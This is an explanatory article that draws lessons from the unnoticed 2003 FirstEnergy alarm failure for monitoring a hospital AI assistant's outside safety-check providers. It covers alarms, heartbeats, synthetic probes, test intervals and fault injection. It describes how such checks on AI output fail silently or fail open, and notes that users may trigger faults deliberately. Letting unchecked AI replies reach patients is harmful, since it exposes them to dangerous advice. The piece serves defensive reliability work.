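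## The blackout of 14 August 2003: how alarms fail and how to test them

A cascade's records protect patients only if somebody learns in time that the checks are failing. Alarms are meant to alert them, but alarm systems can fail silently too. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working and gave no sign of it. Over the next hour and a half, the company lost three major power lines without noticing. The failures grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

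### How the alarms stopped

FirstEnergy's operators monitored the grid through an energy management system, a group of servers that collected measurements and displayed them on screens. One program on those servers sounded an alarm when a line failed or a measurement passed its limit. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), this program stalled at about 14:14 while processing a single event. New data piled up behind that event, and no further alarm reached a screen, a printer or a log.

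The rest of the system still collected correct data and sent it to neighbouring companies. An operator who suspected a problem could have found it by checking the screens one by one. But the operators relied on alarms to know where to look, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was normal. An alarm system can report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function.

| Time | What happened | Who knew |
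|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm program stalled | Nobody |
| 14:20 | Remote terminals began to fail | IT staff, by automatic page; control room, by telephone |
| 14:41 | Main server failed and the backup took over | IT staff, by automatic page |
| 14:54 | Backup server failed | IT staff, by automatic page |
| 15:05 | First major line failed | Nobody in the control room |
| 15:08 | IT staff restarted the main server, with the alarm program still frozen | IT staff, who thought everything was working |
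| 15:32 | Second major line failed | Nobody in the control room |
| 15:41 | Third major line failed | Control room, by telephone at 15:45 |
| 15:42 | An operator told IT staff that the screens weren't updating | Both groups, for the first time |

The backup server didn't help because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state, and it failed 13 minutes later. Similarly, if an unusual reply crashes the check at the first provider in a cascade, the application will send the same reply to the second and may crash that check too.

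After the restart at 15:08, the server's diagnostics correctly showed that all the expected programs were running, but the alarm program still produced no alarms. The IT staff didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again.

### Who was told, and who wasn't

The automatic pages went to the IT staff, who could repair the servers, but not to the people who depended on the alarms. The Task Force found no sign that the IT staff told those people, at either 14:54 or 15:08, that the servers had failed. The IT staff themselves didn't know until 15:42 that the alarms had stopped.

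People outside FirstEnergy tried to warn its control room. At 14:32, neighbouring American Electric Power called about a shared line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it. When American Electric Power called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment, the operator replied that he saw no problem because he had received no alarms. Even after more calls from power plants and other control centres, one operator still thought it might be "somebody else's problem".

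Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to act. The Task Force found that the grid was still secure just before the first line failed at 15:05. Its modelling indicates that cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the failure of a fourth line, which set off the wider blackout at 16:05.

The alarms were only part of the problem. All three lines had touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, and its operators had no simulator training for emergencies. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) wrote the industry's operating rules. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a description of the cause and blames the decisions and omissions of the organisations involved. For an alarm, the relevant decisions are who receives it and what that person then has to do.

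### An alarm on the first missing verdict

A reactive alarm responds to a failure in live traffic. The simplest kind fires on the first fallback or missing verdict. Suppose the fictional hospital has one outside model, with the pattern check as its fallback, and the provider goes down for six hours. At 1,000 replies an hour, about 83 replies get only the weaker pattern check if somebody acts on the alarm after five minutes, and 6,000 do if nobody notices the outage. About one harmful reply gets past the pattern check in the first case and 84 in the second.

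An engineer who has to wake up, find a laptop and log in may need half an hour, and by then the hospital has sent 500 replies. The application should therefore take the first step itself. If no engineer has intervened within five minutes of the alarm, it should stop delivering replies that only the pattern check has passed, and instead offer patients the approved leaflets and the pharmacist's number. After that, a delay by the engineer prolongs the inconvenience but doesn't expose more patients to harmful replies.

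In a cascade of three providers, a fallback from the first to the second isn't a good reason to page anyone. Ordinary timeouts at A, the hospital's first provider, already shift 30 replies an hour to B, so paging someone for each would produce 720 pages a day. People stop responding to alarms that rarely matter, which is called alarm fatigue. Similarly, Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after many permission prompts.

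A reply that gets no verdict from any of the three is more serious. But chance timeouts alone cause one about every seven hours, or 25 a week. The hospital can record the first and page the engineer only if a second follows within five minutes. In a complete outage, the second comes 3.6 seconds after the first, so the rule causes almost no delay. If ordinary timeouts are independent, false pages occur at a rate of

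0.15 × 0.15 × 5/60 = 0.0019 per hour,

or about one every three weeks. The true rate is probably higher, because slow calls tend to come together.

Each alarm also needs a named recipient and a prescribed action:

| Alarm | Fires when | Recipient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | Two replies get no verdict within five minutes | Engineer on duty, by page | Confirm that the application is withholding replies, then find the fault |
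| Many fallbacks | More than 100 replies an hour go to B | Engineer on duty, by ticket | Check A's errors and B's quota |
| Access refused | A provider first returns status 401 or 403 | Manager of the provider account, by page | Replace the key or restore the permission |
| Failed probes | Two batches in a row fail | Engineer and pharmacist on duty, by page | Switch provider and recheck recent replies |
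| Missing heartbeat | Three signals in a row are missing | Second engineer, by telephone | Watch the figures by hand, restart the alarm program and send a test alarm |

The alarm should page one person, then a substitute if the first doesn't respond. If it pages a whole team, everyone can easily assume that somebody else is dealing with it. The pharmacist should get a copy of the first alarm, because at FirstEnergy only the technical staff were paged, and the control-room operators didn't know that their alarms had failed.

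The text of the alarm matters too. The regional grid coordinator received automatic alarms about FirstEnergy's lines that afternoon, but its operators missed them. Each alarm identified only a circuit breaker, so an operator had to look up which line it belonged to. The hospital's page should identify the check and give the time of the first failure, the number of replies affected and the first thing to do.

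### Error budgets, and why they suit a safety check poorly

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a widely used method for deciding when to page somebody. It starts from a service level objective (SLO), for example that 99.9% of requests over 30 days should succeed. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the failures that the operator is prepared to accept. For the hospital's 720,000 monthly replies, that would be 720 failures.

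The burn rate measures how quickly a service uses up its budget:

burn rate = current share of failures / share allowed by the objective.

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 10, it lasts three days. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes. Google suggests these starting points:

| Budget used | Over | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
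| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Ticket |

For paging, the burn rate must also exceed the threshold over a period one-twelfth as long, so that the alarm stops soon after the fault ends.

The method was a response to alarm fatigue. A simpler rule, which alerts whenever the failure rate over the last ten minutes exceeds 0.1%, could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its objective. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* adds that no rule can immediately catch every significant event without raising false alarms or flooding staff with alerts they can't act on.

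Google advises against alerting only when a fault has lasted for a set time, such as ten minutes, because a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten would never trigger the alert. Cloudflare's network kept failing and recovering in November 2025, so such a rule could have missed much of that incident.

Burn-rate alerts would detect a total outage at the hospital within a minute, after about 14 failed checks. They are poor at detecting small, persistent faults. If the check fails on 0.09% of replies, all of them very long, the burn rate is 0.9, which is too low to trigger any alert. If the application fails open, 648 unchecked replies then go out every month. Each of these counts as one failure against the budget, whether it concerns opening hours or a fatal dose. Long replies may well contain more medical advice than short ones, and a user who discovers the fault can trigger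 it on purpose.

A stricter objective doesn't solve this. With a target of 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, and Google notes that many monitoring systems take longer than that to collect their data. At that level the design has to prevent the harm, so the hospital's system must withhold any reply that has no verdict. Google accepts that an operator may want to investigate every failure when requests are rare and valuable, but notes that the alert comes too late for the request that failed.

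The hospital can still use burn rates where a single failure does little damage. They suit the assistant's availability to patients and, if B has a calibrated threshold, fallbacks from A to B. A missing verdict on a reply that has already reached a patient should go on a list for the pharmacist, however much of the error budget remains.

### A heartbeat for the alarm system

Reactive alarms depend on a working alarm program, and FirstEnergy's had stopped. A heartbeat can detect this: the alarm program sends a regular signal to a receiver elsewhere, which raises an alarm when the signal stops. With one signal a minute and an alarm after three missing ones, FirstEnergy's operators would have known by about 14:17 that the program had stopped, 48 minutes before the first line failed.

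This works only if the signal starts in the right place. FirstEnergy's main server ran until 14:41, so a heartbeat from the server would have continued for 27 minutes after the alarms stopped. After the restart, it would have resumed while the alarm program was still frozen. The hospital's heartbeat should therefore be a test alarm that goes through every step a real one does:

1. A small program writes a fake "no verdict" record, marked as a test, every minute.
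2. The alarm program reads the record and creates an alarm with the current time.
3. The messaging service sends the alarm to a receiver outside the hospital's systems.
4. The receiver checks that the time is new, and telephones the second engineer if three minutes pass without a fresh signal.

The time stamp prevents an old signal from passing as a new one. In FirstEnergy's control room, paper charts kept scrolling while the servers were down, with the pens repeating the last valid measurement. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed the flat lines.

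The receiver can also fail, and so can any receiver added to monitor it. A simpler safeguard is a weekly test in which the engineer deliberately stops the heartbeat and checks that the telephone rings.

The alarm path must not use the provider it monitors. A team could easily break this rule by using a model to sort or summarize its alerts. If the same provider serves that model and the safety check, an outage there disables both the check and its alarm. An alarm that counts missing verdicts and compares the total with a threshold needs no model. The alarm should also avoid the gateway that carries the checks and, if possible, run in a different cloud region from them.

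The engineer's manual backup needs the same independence. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, the operators' screens sometimes took 59 seconds to refresh, when they normally refreshed within three. Even an operator who knew that the alarms had stopped would have struggled to monitor the grid by hand.

### How often to test what seldom runs

A heartbeat shows that alarms can get through, but not that the safety check gives the right verdicts. Synthetic probes test the verdicts, using inputs whose correct verdicts are known. They matter most for parts of the system that rarely run, because live traffic reveals little about those parts.

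Provider C, the last in the hospital's cascade, gets about 36 real calls a day, and on average fewer than one of them is harmful. If C began to allow everything, the hospital would need about a week without a block to be fairly sure that C had failed. A batch of 30 harmful probes would reveal the fault at once. Google also recommends artificial traffic for services with few users, but warns that successful test requests can hide failures that affect only real ones, so the hospital should count test and real requests separately.

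Engineers who design industrial safety equipment have a formula for choosing how often to test it. Their main standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety systems such as an automatic valve that keeps a storage tank from overfilling. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish two kinds of dangerous failure in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. A detected failure is noticed almost immediately, so the downtime is mostly repair time. An undetected failure stays hidden until the next test, or until the valve doesn't close when the tank is about to overflow.

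The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) derives the average time without protection. Let λ be the number of undetected failures per hour and *T* the number of hours between tests. Just after a successful test, the probability that the equipment has failed is zero. After *t* hours it is about λ*t*. The average over the whole interval is

(1/*T*) ∫ λ*t* d*t*, from 0 to *T*, which equals λ*T*/2.

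Put less formally, a failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If the hospital's check has one such failure per 1,000 hours, an assumed figure, the formula gives:

| Test interval | Share of time unprotected | Per 720-hour month | Harmful drafts written in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 8.4% | 60 hours | 1,210 |
| Daily | 1.2% | 8.6 hours | 173 |
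| Hourly | 0.05% | 22 minutes | 7 |

The approximation is accurate only when a failure within one test interval is unlikely. For weekly tests, the exact answer is 7.9%. For monthly tests, the approximation gives 36%, but the exact answer is 29%.

Repair time adds to the time a check is out of action. If a test finds the fault after half an hour on average and the engineer takes two hours to fix it, the check is out of action for two and a half hours per failure, or 0.25% of the time. Testing every minute would barely improve this, because the repair would still take two hours. Lundteigen and Rausand leave out repair time when the equipment under protection is in a safe state during the repair. The hospital meets this condition by failing closed as soon as a probe finds the fault.

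The tests also have to find the faults. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, split failures into those that the regular test can reveal, a share *c*, and those that stay hidden until a full overhaul every *T*₂ hours:

share unprotected ≈ *c*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*T*₂/2.

Suppose the hourly probes can find 80% of faults, and a pharmacist's monthly review of real replies finds the rest. The hospital is then unprotected 7.2% of the time, almost as much as with weekly tests that find everything. If the probes could find 95% of faults, this would fall to 1.8%, while running the original probes twice as often would reduce it by only about 0.02 percentage points. The hospital should therefore focus on writing more varied probes.

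Backup providers shouldn't all be tested at the same time. Suppose the hospital tests A on the hour, B at 20 past and C at 40 past, and tests the other two immediately whenever one fails. It then finds a fault common to all three within 20 minutes instead of an hour. The 61508 Association recommends this kind of follow-up because a fault in one component may also be present in its backups.

The formula has two limits when applied to software. First, it assumes random hardware failures at a constant rate, but any new software release can introduce a fault into every copy at once. Second, Lundteigen and Rausand intend the measure for equipment needed less than once a year. The hospital's main check receives a harmful draft every three minutes, so a complete failure to block would show in the block rate within an hour. The formula is more useful for provider C, the pattern check and the alarm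 path.

FirstEnergy's bug depended on an unusual combination of events and alarms on the grid, so it was most likely to appear in abnormal conditions, when operators most needed the alarms. Assuming a constant failure rate would therefore have been badly misleading. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) quotes Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, which made the system, as saying that its users had run it for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. An engineer who assumed a constant rate could have concluded from this that such failures happen less than once in a million hours.

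### Cutting off the provider on purpose

GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the bug in roughly a million lines of code. It was a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of processes. Two processes could write to the same data at the same time, within a window of milliseconds, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The engineers reproduced the fault by adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms.

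Unum doubted that more testing would have found the fault beforehand, and he may be right, since the engineers already knew what they were looking for by the time they found it. But deliberate delays exposed a fault that three million hours of ordinary use had not. This method, called fault injection, is much easier to apply to a safety check, because the most important failures are already known.

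AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), the notes to a podcast on software testing, recommends causing a timeout or server error in the external safety service during an active chat. The tester then confirms that the application stops safely, records the failure and sends no unchecked reply. The notes also recommend testing whether any background task can call the main model without going through the safety check.

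The hospital's test should go beyond the log and follow the failure all the way to the engineer's telephone:

1. In a test copy of the application, the tester replaces the provider's address with that of a small program that can imitate different faults.
2. The tester sends one harmful and one harmless reply through the output check.
3. The tester compares the application's result with the correct one, and confirms that neither reply went out without a verdict.
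4. The tester notes when the alarm arrives, who receives it and whether that person knows what to do.
5. The tester restores the provider and sends the two replies again, to confirm that the check blocks one and allows the other.

FirstEnergy's IT staff missed step 5 when they relied on the server's diagnostics. They should also have sent a test alarm.

| Injected fault | Correct result | Correct alarm |
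|---|---|---|
| A refuses the connection | B gives the verdict | Fallback count rises |
| A accepts the connection but never answers | B gives the verdict after 1.2 seconds | Fallback count rises |
| A returns status 401 | B gives the verdict, and calls to A stop | Page to the account manager |
| A returns an empty answer | B gives the verdict | Fallback count rises |
| All three providers are unreachable | NO_VERDICT, and the application withholds the reply | Page to the engineer |
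| A answers "safe" to everything | The harmful reply goes out | Failed probes |
| The alarm program freezes | Normal verdicts | Missing heartbeat |

The second fault, a connection that stays open without an answer, tests whether the timeout works at all. Developers who test only by switching the provider off may see only a refused connection, which fails in milliseconds and which most programs handle. The application can't detect the sixth fault itself, so that test passes if the probes detect it.

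A test copy can differ from the live system in its keys, settings or alarm recipients, so the hospital should occasionally inject faults into live traffic as well. If it cuts off all three providers for 5% of replies over ten minutes, about eight patients get a fixed message instead of an answer. The switch that causes the fault should turn itself off after ten minutes so that a forgotten test doesn't become a real outage. Some tests should come without warning to the engineer on duty, because an engineer who expects an alarm would respond faster than usual.

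### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks

European law will require some of this for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*), these systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, both within the system and in the environment where it operates. An outage at an outside provider therefore appears to be covered either way, and the operator can't argue that the failed model belonged to somebody else.

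The article is less definite about the means. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so other solutions are possible. *Recital 75*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens. For the hospital, a cascade is a backup plan and failing closed is a fail-safe plan. These provisions don't mention alarms or set how often anyone must test a backup.

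Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. The article's phrase "as resilient as possible" sets no measurable level, so a degraded fallback could arguably count as a backup plan even if it caught only 30% of harmful replies.

The requirements don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The hospital would first have to work out whether its assistant counts as high-risk. If it does, dated results from fault-injection tests would be better evidence of resilience than a diagram showing three providers.
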